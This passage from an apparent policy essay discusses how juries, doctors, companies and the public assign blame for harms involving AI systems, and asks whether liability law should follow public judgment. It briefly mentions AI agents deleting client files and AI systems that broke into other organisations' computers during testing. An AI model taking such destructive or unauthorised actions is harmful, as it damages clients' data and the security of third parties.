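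Doctors who accepted AI advice to give the standard dose scored highest, at 5.45, and those who rejected it scored lowest, at 4.74. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, doctors who accepted the advice scored 5.16 and those who rejected it scored 5.03, not a significant difference. So jurors seem to give weight to both standard practice and the AI's advice, and they are hardest on a doctor who goes against both. In German malpractice cases, independent medical experts largely decide whether the doctor was careful, so Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German physicians. Like the jurors, they rated a doctor who rejected standard advice lower than one who accepted it, at 5.31 against 6.03.

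Jurors' ratings of the doctors differed only modestly, and the average juror thought even the lowest-rated doctor fairly reasonable. Negligence law lets jurors decide what a careful doctor would do, so they are not nullifying the law when they treat AI advice as relevant. Scholars had feared that the law would clash with good medical use of AI, but jurors would apparently soften that clash just by applying the standard in their own way.

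Jurors may be harsher on radiologists who miss a problem that an AI system spotted, as mock jurors were in a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. Two groups, of 652 and 682 people, read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed, jurors sided with the patient half the time. That fell to a third when jurors learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

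The same researchers and others published a second experiment in March 2026, in which nearly 300 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had overruled an AI that correctly flagged a scan. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 75% of jurors held them at fault, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Jurors may simply have thought the radiologist who read the scan twice was more careful. The co-author Grayson Baird worries that radiologists will stop disagreeing with AI because a wrong disagreement counts against them in court, and that patients will undergo unnecessary tests as a result. AJMC (2026) notes that the experiment can't predict the outcomes of real trials.

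### Two fatal crashes

Real verdicts on AI are still rare, and the best-known ones involve cars. In April 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, was reaching for his dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator. He settled with the victims separately.

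In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The jury assigned most of the fault to the driver, who had the last chance to prevent the crash, a division that resembles Avery's results. But it also punished Tesla far more heavily than the company's 33% share of the fault would suggest. Jurors answered separate questions about fault and punishment, so they could blame the driver more and still condemn Tesla. Under a no-fault fund, they would not have been asked about punishment.

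After a self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, faced criminal charges. Vasquez was supposed to watch the road but had been looking down before the crash. In March 2019, the prosecutors reviewing the case said they had found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

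Federal crash investigators had named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, and had also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its test drivers. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, but only its employee, Vasquez, was convicted.

This looks like a moral crumple zone, but the prosecutors may have had ordinary reasons for their choice. To convict the company, they would have needed to prove it was criminally negligent, whereas they had video of a distracted driver. The light sentence could mean that officials thought others shared the blame with Vasquez, as Kahan's argument would predict, or it could be the usual result of a plea bargain. Nobody has shown that anyone in the case thought the law itself was unfair.

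The Tesla verdict is also poor evidence of nullification, because the jury applied ordinary rules of product liability and fault. Nor does it show how juries in general decide such cases. Two California juries sided with Tesla in other Autopilot cases in 2023, and Tesla has settled further cases before trial, so the verdicts come from an unusual selection of disputes. The two crashes do show that an American jury will hold a car maker partly liable even when a distracted driver was mostly at fault, and that prosecutors will charge an operator but not the company. Testing whether juries bend AI liability rules would take a comparison like Best and Donohue's, using hundreds of verdicts from states with different rules.

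## How users, companies and the public respond to liability they find misplaced

Most people affected by an AI liability rule will never go to court, and they make their choices before any lawsuit. The accounting firm decides whether to buy an agent, its employee whether to admit a deletion, the developer whether to add a confirmation step, and the client whether to complain. Any of them might choose differently if they thought the law blamed the wrong party, though that would not always break a rule.

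### A ruling that people disagree with

The closest test of the theory for AI comes from research on self-driving cars. In *Psychological consequences of legal responsibility misattribution associated with automated vehicles*, Liu, Du and Li (2021) gave 1,524 people a story, modelled on the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, in which a distracted driver and a malfunctioning automated system together caused a crash. Participants chose one of five ways to divide liability between the driver and the manufacturer, from the driver bearing all of it to bearing none. Slightly more than half thought the driver should bear all or most of it.

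The researchers then told each participant that one of the five divisions, picked at random, was the actual one. The further it was from the participant's own choice, the less fair they found it, the less acceptable they found the crash, and the less willing they were to trust or buy a self-driving car. This happened whether the division was too hard on the driver or on the manufacturer, but the reaction was stronger when it was too hard on the driver.

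Paschalidis, Zhai and Guo (2023), in *The Twofold Role of Legal Liability Misattribution*, measured only intention to buy, among 1,524 people in China. A ruling that put more liability on the driver than participants wanted made them less willing to buy, while one that put less on the driver than they wanted had no significant effect. In their statistical model, the first ruling reduced willingness to buy by lowering trust, provoking negative feelings and making the crash seem less acceptable. The two papers share a co-author, Peng Liu, and have the same number of participants and the same crash, so they are probably two analyses of one survey.

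Declining to buy a self-driving car breaks no law, and nobody in the story had a rule to follow, so the result does not show noncompliance. It may also have little to do with justice. Someone asked about buying the car is likely to imagine being its driver. A ruling that is hard on the driver warns them of a cost they might have to pay, while a ruling that is hard on the manufacturer costs them nothing directly. That alone could explain why only one kind of mismatch made people less willing to buy. The findings about trust and anger fit a moral reaction better, but the researchers randomised only the ruling, so the anger may have accompanied the reluctance to buy without causing it.

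The two kinds of mismatch also affected different people. Participants who wanted the driver to bear all the liability could not see a ruling they found too hard on the driver, because none of the five rulings went further than that. Everyone who did see such a ruling had wanted the manufacturer to bear at least some of the liability, and some of them may have been wary of self-driving cars from the start.

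Still, lost sales can make a company respond to public opinion it would otherwise ignore. If small firms hear that the customer always pays when an AI agent deletes something, some will not buy agents, and developers will have a commercial reason to want a rule that is easier on users.

### Doctors who expect blame either way

Doctors are the best-studied professional users of AI, and they have long changed their behaviour out of fear of lawsuits. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) describes the two usual forms of this "defensive medicine", which are ordering extra tests and specialist referrals, and no longer offering treatments that seem risky. Defensive medicine raises costs and does not clearly improve care. The paper also cites research showing that doctors misjudge their legal risk, and that their perception of it often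 stays the same when the law changes.

Theories that assume people react to the law's actual content have a problem if people don't know what the law says. A balanced rule on medical AI might not reassure doctors who never learn of it, while a rumour that doctors always get the blame could change how they practise.

Mansi and Riedl interviewed 10 physicians about an imaginary system that recommends drug doses. The physicians worried that in a busy hospital they and their colleagues would default to its answer. Mansi and Riedl, like Price and colleagues, point out that fear of liability can make doctors defer to a system or ignore it, depending on when they expect to be blamed.

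Some doctors expect to be blamed in every case. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one interviewee imagined trusting a machine's assessment of a patient who then died by suicide, and concluded that "It's still the psychiatrist's fault." A British GP interviewed for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* wanted the technology company to take liability for mistakes, and would otherwise let the software flag problems but not make decisions. But only three of the 20 clinicians in that study mentioned the legal risk of going against an AI tool, and two thought AI could protect them by recording the reasons for a treatment.

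*AI on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) uses a mathematical model to work out when a doctor worried about liability would consult an AI system. Consulting it produces a second opinion that a court may later see. An opinion that agrees with the doctor helps the defence, but one that disagrees forces the doctor to change the plan or go against the advice and risk having that used in a lawsuit. When the doctor is confident, the system will probably agree, so consulting it is safe but adds little. Disagreement is more likely when the doctor is unsure, so the doctor may avoid the system when it could help most.

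The same incentive appears whether courts use the AI's advice to enforce today's standard of care or treat the advice as a new standard. A more accurate system can even make the doctor more hesitant, presumably because overruling it is harder to defend. Tinglong Dai told Johns Hopkins Medicine, in *Liability Concerns* (2023), that the model predicts doctors will overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them. The study modeled rational doctors and did not observe real ones treating patients.

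Utah is running a pilot in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, and a bill in Congress would let AI systems qualify as prescribers. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians about agents that prescribe without a clinician's approval. No more than about 5% supported this for any type of new prescription. Support was highest, at only 23.5%, for refilling low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions.

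When the researchers asked what the AI community was neglecting, the main worry among the 67 people who replied was that clinicians would be unfairly blamed for the machine's mistakes. One wrote that if clinicians were held responsible at all, "I would never want to use AI". Another thought that clinicians who take on the liability should be paid for it.

But the same clinicians gave many other reasons for their opposition, such as AI's dosing errors, incomplete medical records and the influence of drug companies, so moving all liability to the developer might not win them over. Most respondents also came from a single hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues suspect that people with strong objections were more likely to reply.

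The survey also asked who was responsible when a patient had a serious reaction to a drug the agent had prescribed. Clinicians held the developer, the regulator and the health system more responsible than the doctor and patient. The gap was smallest when the agent had admitted it was unsure and the doctor had reviewed the case and agreed with it. So clinicians accepted some responsibility, and accepted more when they had a real decision to make.

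Professionals don't agree on a better rule either. The systematic review *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* found no consensus on who should answer for AI mistakes. Some doctors in Oman favoured sharing liability with manufacturers, while respondents to an international survey put the main responsibility on the doctor. Only 3% of the studies reviewed mentioned malpractice. Many doctors may not know the present rule. In the international survey *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals*, just 41.6% of respondents thought responsibilities and liabilities were clear, and 81.4% feared that colleagues would come to accept AI recommendations without thinking.

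### Does telling people they are responsible make them careful?

One argument for holding users liable is that liability will make them check the AI's work. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 Chinese physicians, 24 in each of four groups. For each of 10 written cases, the physicians made a diagnosis, saw one from OpenAI's AI model GPT-5.2, and could then change their own.

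One group learned that the physician was fully responsible for the outcome, and another learned that the physician and the AI developer shared responsibility equally. A third group saw the reminder about responsibility whenever the physician and the AI disagreed. A control group had none of these arrangements. The second column of figures shows the gap between the physicians' confidence and their accuracy, where 0 is a perfect match.

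| Arrangement | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 60% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 50% | 0.38 |
| Reminder at each disagreement | 72% | 0.04 |

Full responsibility made no measurable difference. Equal responsibility made the physicians' confidence a much less reliable sign of whether they were right. It may also have made them less accurate, though that drop could be due to chance. Only the reminders clearly helped. Liu and Wu suspect that physicians who share responsibility leave some of the thinking to the AI, but they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt.

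The groups were small, and nobody faced a real patient or a real lawsuit. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that liability will make users careful. The accounting firm could tell its employee that they are responsible for everything the agent does, and the employee might still type the same vague instruction. A question from the agent just before the deletion would probably do more to make the employee careful, though Avery's results suggest that the question could count against the employee in court.

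### Keeping quiet about AI

Users who expect to be blamed unfairly can also use AI without mentioning it. This would damage a liability system more than refusing to use AI, because a victim who doesn't know an agent was involved can't sue its developer.

People already have reasons other than liability to keep quiet about their AI use. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelance workers and their clients, found that the most common approach among freelancers was to disclose AI use only if the client asked. Fewer than one in ten said they would bring it up themselves, although about a quarter of clients expected them to. Most kept quiet because they worried about falling behind and wanted to get more work done, not because they feared the client's reaction. A rule that made users pay for every AI mistake would give them another reason to stay silent.

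Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, offers rare evidence from people doing paid work. He hired 450 American freelancers to sort images with AI recommendations, and told them an evaluator would help decide who got a better-paid second job. When the evaluator could see only their accuracy, workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, the rate fell to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

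They did this although they knew the evaluator was supposed to judge only expected accuracy. Their fear was reasonable, because when Almog rehired some of the workers to rate one another, they penalised someone slightly more for following three AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer.

This evidence concerns reputation, not liability, but it shows that people will give up some performance, and risk losing work, to avoid looking too dependent on a machine. Courts and regulators often want a record of when people relied on AI, and keeping that record may discourage good uses of it.

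TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’* reports that one in seven Britons feared an AI agent could get them into legal trouble, and that many would blame the agent's designer. InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026), in Ukrainian, appears to cover the same poll, of 2,000 British adults. A third would give an agent no control over their lives, while 27% preferred one that prepares an action and waits for approval. Among those aged 18 to 24, 21% worried about legal trouble.

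In the InternetUA article, lawyer Jonathan Armstrong said that in most cases users will be responsible for what their AI does, even if it surprises them. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes the milder view that a user who took reasonable care would normally not be liable in negligence. The public may therefore be reacting to a harsher rule than English courts are likely to apply.

### Why companies may obey a rule they think unfair

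Research on corporate compliance mostly concerns pollution, workplace safety and business crime. In a 1996 study, the criminologists Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson gave business students and executives stories about price-fixing, bribery and similar offences, and asked how likely they would be to do the same. The risk of punishment hardly mattered to people who thought the act was seriously wrong, but it mattered a good deal to those with weaker moral objections.

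Few managers can have strong moral feelings about whether an agent should ask before deleting files, so on this evidence their behaviour will depend mainly on costs. The evidence also suggests that moral disagreement matters less here than in the cases Robinson and Darley had in mind, since a manager who merely thinks strict liability is unfair has no moral objection to adding a confirmation step.

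Inspections also change what companies do. Because California safety inspectors chose some workplaces at random, the economists David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson could compare them with similar workplaces that were not chosen. In their 2012 study, injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces. The economists did not measure whether managers thought the safety rules were fair, and the fall in injuries did not depend on anyone persuading managers that they were.

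Fines on other companies seem to work more subtly. Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan surveyed 233 American firms for a study published in 2005. After hearing about penalties for breaking environmental law, 63% had taken a step to improve their own compliance. Most already complied for other reasons, and the news reminded them to check their procedures and reassured them that competitors were not getting away with violations. That reassurance could matter for AI, because a developer that resents paying for its agents' mistakes will resent it more if its rivals don't pay.

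Liability differs from these examples because nobody inspects anything beforehand. A developer ordered to pay damages has little choice, since the court can seize its assets. Whether it takes precautions depends on how much it expects to pay. Suppose each year one customer in 10,000 causes someone to lose a $100,000 archive. A developer that paid every time would expect to pay $10 a year per customer, and would add a confirmation step if it cost less than that. If only one victim in 20 recovered damages, the expected payment would drop to 50 cents, and a developer that cared only about money might leave the step out. Victims who don't bring claims could therefore weaken the rule much more than managers who dislike it.

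### Moving the cost and fighting the rule

Companies can also comply with a liability rule while arranging for someone else to bear the cost. Nguyen and colleagues leave developers and deployers to negotiate how they divide liability, but a small accounting firm accepts a large software company's standard terms without negotiating, and those terms often cap what the seller owes. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the previous 12 months' fees.

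If the accounting firm pays $50 a month for its agent under a similar cap, it can recover at most $600 from the developer. After the client is paid $100,000, the firm or its insurer bears the other $99,400. The client never signed the contract, so the cap doesn't stop it from suing the developer directly, but it may find suing the firm easier. Colorado's new law limits this kind of shifting only for discrimination.

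Contracts can also move liability towards the developer without a change in the law. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers, and pay any resulting damages, if copyright owners sued them over what its Copilot assistants produced. Customers were worried about bearing this risk, and taking it on helped Microsoft sell the product.

Insurance spreads the cost further, and an insurer may require backups or staff training before it will cover a firm that uses agents. Firms can't rely on that cover, though. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, so a small firm could find out after an agent deletes data that it has no cover.

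Customers often pay part of the cost of liability through higher prices, and Awad and colleagues note that uncertainty about future liability also raises prices. People notice higher prices much less than a court ruling, so a rule they would resent if they saw who finally pays may cause little anger.

A company that still objects to a rule can lawfully resist it. It can lobby, as technology investors have done over state AI laws, or settle lawsuits, which pays the victims and avoids a public finding about what the company did. In January 2026 Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play invented characters, and Google agreed to settle lawsuits from families who blamed the chatbots for their children's deaths or self-harm. The families avoided a long trial, and the courts never decided whether the companies were at fault.

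A company that finds liability misplaced can also leave the market. The American aircraft maker Cessna stopped building small piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. In 1994 Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna went back to building them. Demand for small planes had also collapsed, so liability was probably only part of the reason Cessna stopped. A software company can withdraw more easily, by switching off a feature in one country, and can threaten to do so when it lobbies.

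None of this is disobedience, and a large company that dislikes a liability rule has little need to break it. Robinson and Darley's theory may fit small companies better, because they can't afford lobbyists and may never have read the rule.

### What the public does about it

YouGov asked the British public who bore the most responsibility for recent incidents in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers during testing. 56% chose the company that built and deployed the system, 14% the individual researchers or engineers, and 7% the organisations whose systems were breached. The answers hardly varied by age, except that people over 65 were somewhat more likely to blame individuals.

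But most people who feel wronged don't go to court. In a 1980 survey of American households, Richard Miller and Austin Sarat found that out of every 1,000 people with a grievance worth at least $1,000, 718 complained to the other side, 103 used a lawyer and 50 went to court. Many of the others got something by complaining, but a rule that relies on victims to sue will still reach only some of the cases it covers. The accounting firm's client lost enough to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile, but someone who lost a few hundred dollars to a faulty agent probably wouldn't hire one.

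Those who do sue often want more than money. In 1994 Charles Vincent and colleagues published a survey of 227 British patients and relatives taking legal action over medical care. Besides compensation, the respondents wanted an explanation, an assurance that the same thing would not happen to others, and staff to be held to account. Like the Pike River families, such claimants might not be satisfied with payment alone, and some may also look for accountability outside the courts.

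Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She sued the company and Google, and in September 2025 she testified before a Senate committee. The next month California passed a law that lets people sue companion chatbot operators that break its safety rules.

Voters may also put pressure on legislators. *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, found that support for more active regulation of AI is overwhelming and that views on AI increasingly affect how people vote. One participant, a former teacher, said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."

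This does not fit neatly with the theory of empirical desert. People who think the law is too easy on AI companies seem to want more law, which would be unlikely if they had lost faith in it. They could lose faith if legislators kept ignoring them, and neither survey measured whether people would be less willing to obey the law, report a crime or serve on a jury. For now, a legislature that shields developers from liability is more likely to face angry voters and further lawsuits than widespread disobedience.

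## Whether liability law should follow public blame

A legislature could accept that an unpopular AI liability rule will lose some compliance and still think the rule worth having. The choice depends on what it would gain and lose by following public judgment instead, and on whether it can reduce the clash between the rule and public intuition in some other way.

### The case for matching public judgment

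Robinson and Darley defend following public blame on practical grounds, arguing that people cooperate more with a legal system whose judgments they share. Robinson has since added other arguments. In *Democratizing Criminal Law* (2017), he calls the public's view the best practical approximation of what people truly deserve. Philosophers still disagree about what people deserve, and someone drafting a criminal code can't wait for them to agree.

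Robinson and Wilt (2021), in *Undemocratic Crimes*, add a democratic argument from the legal scholar Joshua Kleinfeld that people in a democracy should be able to see themselves as having made their laws. Elections are not enough for this if the legislature keeps passing laws that contradict what most voters think is right.

Robinson and Wilt believe this applies to law in general, but they concede that people have detailed intuitions about crime and lack comparable ones in many other fields. That matters for AI because mock jurors disagreed widely about how to divide the fault for accidents, so a legislature often has no detailed public judgment to write into a statute. The democratic argument works better against particular results that most people would probably reject, such as leaving the accounting firm's client to bear the whole loss when a careless company could pay.

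### Which intuitions, and how much they should count

The legal scholar Adam Kolber raised three objections to empirical desert in a 2009 critique, which Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein cite. One is that the theory's supporters picked the intuitions that suited them and ignored others.

Robinson and Wilt cite an experiment by Kevin Carlsmith in which people choosing a punishment could look up different kinds of information about the crime. In the first round, 97% asked how wrong the act was, and hardly anyone asked about deterrence or the offender's future danger. So people seem to consider what an offender deserves even when no one prompts them to.

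People can change their minds about punishment when they learn more about the offender. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein asked 68 people to sentence six offenders, then told them how each had responded to treatment or changed afterwards. After hearing that a violent teenager's treatment had worked, 85% changed the sentence, and on average they cut it by 71%. For a murderer who had found religion and paid the victim's family, 61% left the sentence unchanged.

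Survey answers about whom to blame in an AI case could depend on whether respondents are told, for example, that the developer could easily have added a confirmation step or that the firm had insurance. A legislature that wants to follow public judgment therefore has to decide for itself which facts the public should consider.

Kolber also objects that nobody has shown how much compliance should count against the law's other goals. Robinson's usual answer is that criminal law gives up less than it seems by following public intuitions, because harsher punishment deters crime much less in practice than in theory. That answer fits AI companies badly, because many offenders don't know what sentence they risk, while a developer can pay lawyers to read the liability rules and accountants to estimate their cost.

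### The party best placed to prevent the harm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. That party may not be the one people blame.

Suppose 10,000 firms use the same agent, and each year it deletes one client's archive at one of them, at a cost of $100,000. The developer could prevent nine in ten deletions by adding a confirmation step, which would cost $2 per firm per year, or $20,000 in total. Each firm could instead train its staff, but that would cost far more than the $10 a year the average firm loses to deletions. If the developer has to pay for deletions, it adds the step, which saves a net $70,000 a year across all parties. If the public blames the employees and the law follows, the firms or their employees pay, training is still not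 worth the money, and the developer adds the step only if customers demand it.

The resentment caused by making the developer pay would have to do roughly $70,000 of damage a year, or $7 per firm, to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely for a rule about software, because the experiments found only a weak link between unfair laws and disobedience. If the confirmation step saved very little, public opinion could reasonably decide who should be liable.

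Experience with older schemes also suggests that it matters who pays. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that deaths at work in the United States would have been more than 20% higher without workers' compensation, which charges large employers more if they have a bad accident record. No-fault car insurance spares many careless drivers a lawsuit, and Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that it increased traffic deaths, though other economists found no such effect.

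Blame and prevention conflict less than they first appear to, because people consider whether someone could have prevented the harm when they assign blame. They also readily blame developers. But the way people divide blame can still differ from the way that would prevent the most harm. In their story about lost data, Nguyen and colleagues told mock jurors that the company could easily have built a feature that asked before deleting files. The jurors still put an average of 41% of the fault on the victim, who had ignored an offer of free backups. Both precautions would have been easy, but a backup would have protected only that victim's server, while the company's feature would have protected all its customers.

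Liability that follows public blame could reward the wrong precautions. Avery's results suggest that a confirmation box can move blame to the employee who clicks it, so a developer might add one even if it prevented few deletions.

### Beliefs that lawmakers think mistaken

Kolber's remaining objection is that relying on empirical desert can be dishonest. Some supporters of empirical desert care only about the consequences of punishment and think the public is wrong to believe that offenders deserve to suffer. If they punish according to that belief to keep people obedient, they are exploiting what they regard as a mistake. Many philosophers hold that a moral system should rest on principles that its supporters could announce publicly without undermining them. If a minister announced that the employee must pay because the public wrongly thinks this is fair and will be more law-abiding as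 a result, the policy would probably not have that effect on many people.

The democratic argument avoids this problem. A legislature can say openly that it follows public judgment because the law belongs to the public. Rudyak (2019), in *Promoting Equality Through Empirical Desert*, considers the charges of deception and exploitation overstated. These charges also have less force in AI cases, where lawmakers often share the public's belief that careless companies should be held responsible for the harm they cause.

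A more familiar worry is that the public's intuitions may be immoral. Critics point to the slave-owning South and Nazi Germany, where a law that matched popular opinion could have been monstrous. Robinson replies that moral philosophers also rely on intuitions, so they struggle to show when the public's are wrong. He and Darley accepted that empirical desert, meaning what the public thinks people deserve, should sometimes give way to what they truly deserve. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein note that Robinson and Darley offered no method for deciding when.

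Rudyak argues that the theory's scientific method already makes it nearly immune to this objection, but would still add a minimal commitment to equality and non-discrimination. In an AI case, researchers could tell participants that employees of different races or sexes typed the same vague instruction. If participants blamed some employees more than others, the legislature would ignore the difference.

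This safeguard would not catch the prejudices that the AI experiments have found. Judges put more fault on a self-driving taxi than on a human driver in the same accident, and Avery's participants put too much fault on the person a machine had handed control to. A commitment to equality between groups of people gives us no way to tell whether either judgment is an error.

### Departing from desert up to a limit

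Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein would use desert mainly as an outer limit on sentences. Under what they call preventive justice, guilt would still depend mostly on desert, but the sentence would aim to keep the offender from reoffending, through treatment, supervision or prison. Courts would avoid such a sentence only if it departed so far from what people thought the offender deserved that it risked causing more crime than it prevented.

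Civil courts cannot adjust damages the way criminal courts adjust sentences, because damages normally match the loss. Taken literally, the proposal would keep liability with whoever deserved it and let a court or regulator choose the response most likely to prevent another accident, such as ordering the developer to add a confirmation step or the firm to keep backups. The reasoning behind the proposal would also let a legislature make a blameless developer pay, provided that the public reaction did less harm than the rule prevented.

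Robinson criticised the proposal in 2014 with Joshua Barton and Matthew Lister. Slobogin (2014), in *Empirical Desert and Preventive Justice*, answered that the two sides really disagree about how useful a system built on public views of desert would be. Robinson and Wilt maintain that even a small loss of moral credibility produces a small loss of obedience, so every mismatch with public views does some harm. Slobogin thinks only extreme departures from those views cause serious problems. Most of the experiments compared roughly fair outcomes with very unfair ones, so they can't show whether obedience declines gradually or only past some threshold.

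Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein point out that many American states have criminal laws that consistently depart from public opinion, with no apparent increase in disobedience. This is only weak evidence, because states differ in so many ways. One possible explanation is that people don't know about the mismatch. Slobogin had made a similar suggestion in *Some Hypotheses About Empirical Desert* (2011), in a list of ten possible weaknesses in Robinson's theory.

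Slobogin's view seems the better guide for AI liability. Few people will learn which of two software companies paid for a lost archive, so a modest mismatch between the law and public blame should do little damage to compliance. Lawmakers would have to worry more about cases that reach the news, such as when a court bankrupts a junior employee or a family gets nothing after a death.

### Whether the law can change the judgment

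The argument so far treats public judgment as fixed. Robinson and Kurzban, in *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, find that people across cultures largely agree about violence, theft and deceit. They and Owen Jones have argued that these shared intuitions come from an evolved mechanism. *Defending a Social Learning Explanation* replies that people could have learned them from one another. Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010) also argue against fixed intuitions, but they note that Jones and Kurzban accept that a person's social environment plays a crucial role. Whether the shared intuitions evolved or were learned, judgments about vague instructions to software should be easier to change than judgments about murder, since hardly anyone grew up making judgments about such instructions.

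Laws may themselves change public blame somewhat. *Between law and conscience*, by Mane Kara-Yakoubian, Jonathan Fugelsang and Alexander Walker, reports four experiments with 1,053 people in Canada, which Kara-Yakoubian (2026) summarises in *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral*. Participants read about ten acts in imaginary countries, such as burning a flag, hunting deer or abandoning a shopping cart, and were told whether each was illegal. They judged the same act as more wrong, and the person who did it as less moral, when it was illegal.

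The effect appeared even when the person broke the law by accident, and whether the law came from a democracy or a dictatorship. In three of the four experiments, it was larger among people who valued respect for authority. In the last experiment, the researchers also varied whether local people approved of the act. Legality had the largest effect when the law and local opinion agreed, and no statistically significant effect when they conflicted.

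The finding should encourage legislators who act early. Where people have no settled view about what an AI agent may do, a new rule might help to build support for itself. Once people have decided that careless users are to blame, a law that excuses those users may persuade very few of them.

But the experiments were about illegal acts, and a strict liability rule doesn't make anything illegal. Under that rule, the developer can legally sell an agent with no confirmation step and pays when something goes wrong, so people may draw no moral lesson from it. A law that banned agents from deleting client records without asking would probably change more minds.

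The experiments compared "illegal" with "not illegal", so part of the gap could also come from people judging an act less harshly when they learned it was allowed. If so, a law that declared users not responsible for their agents might make carelessness seem more acceptable. However, participants only rated other people's morals, and the experiments did not measure whether they obeyed the law.

### Ways to reduce a clash

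A legislature can separate compensation from blame. An insurer or public fund could pay the accounting firm's client $100,000 within weeks, and a regulator could then investigate and publish what the developer knew about the risk. New Zealand does something similar in medicine. Its accident scheme covers patients injured by treatment, and they can complain separately to a commissioner, who can publicly find that a doctor or hospital violated their rights.

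Workers' compensation suggests that schemes that pay without assigning blame can last, but the Pike River mine disaster suggests that families may still want someone held responsible for a death. Many clients who lost an archive would probably be content with the money. The fund would have to charge developers with bad records more, because otherwise developers would have less reason to add the confirmation step.

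Legislators can also give their reasons. Robinson and Wilt want legislatures to commission proper studies of public opinion before passing a criminal law, much as they might order an environmental impact report, and to explain publicly any rule that conflicts with the results. A permanent commission would help with the research. They expect the duty to explain to limit the damage from such rules and to discourage legislatures from passing some of them.

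Explanations changed the sentences chosen by Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein's American participants but not the judgments in the Korean pilot, perhaps because the Americans learned a concrete fact about the case they were judging. A government that wants the public to accept developer liability might do better to publish how many deletions a confirmation step has prevented than to explain the theory of deterrence.

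Letting victims be heard relies on legitimacy, which Bowers and Robinson distinguish from moral credibility. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students thought a decision about their workload was fairer if they could give their opinion, even after the experimenter had made it. In a survey published the same year, American injury victims and defendants who had a trial or an arbitration hearing thought the process was fairer than those whose lawyers settled privately.

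A hospital system at the University of Michigan went further and began telling patients about mistakes, explaining them, and offering compensation where the hospital was at fault. Lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits, according to a 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues. The study had no comparison hospital, so other changes may explain part of the fall. The accounting firm could similarly show the client the agent's logs and let the client ask questions before anyone discusses money. This would be cheap, but Mullen and Nadler's abortion study suggests it might do little for people with strong moral convictions.

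Nguyen and colleagues' proposal of joint and several liability deals with a different problem, a victim who wins but can't collect. Suppose a client loses $100,000, and a jury puts 10% of the fault on the client, 30% on the developer and 60% on the accounting firm, which has gone out of business with no money or insurance. If each defendant pays only its own share, the client collects $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the client can collect $90,000 from the developer. A model American statute instead divides the firm's unpaid share between the client and the developer in proportion to their fault, so the developer would pay $75,000.

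A careful developer would still owe nothing. The proposal has precedents in Nevada and Oregon, which usually make each careless defendant pay only its own share but make exceptions for pollution and hazardous waste. Nguyen and colleagues hope the rule would lead AI companies to invest more in safety and insurance, but concede it could burden small companies.

A developer that is 30% at fault but pays 90% of the loss may well feel wronged, and some of the public may agree. Nguyen and colleagues didn't ask their mock jurors whether the rule was fair. Research on real juries by the legal scholar Valerie Hans is somewhat reassuring. She found that jurors didn't simply look for the defendant with the most money. They held companies to a higher standard than individuals, but they were also suspicious of people who claimed to be injured.

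That suspicion matters because the proposal doesn't help when some of the blame shifts to the victim. In the example, the accounting firm's client loses $10,000 under all three rules. A legislature could forbid juries to assign fault to anyone who had no control over the AI system or the data it could reach. The client would then collect the full $100,000 from the developer, but the server owner who ignored two emails about backups could still lose part of an award.
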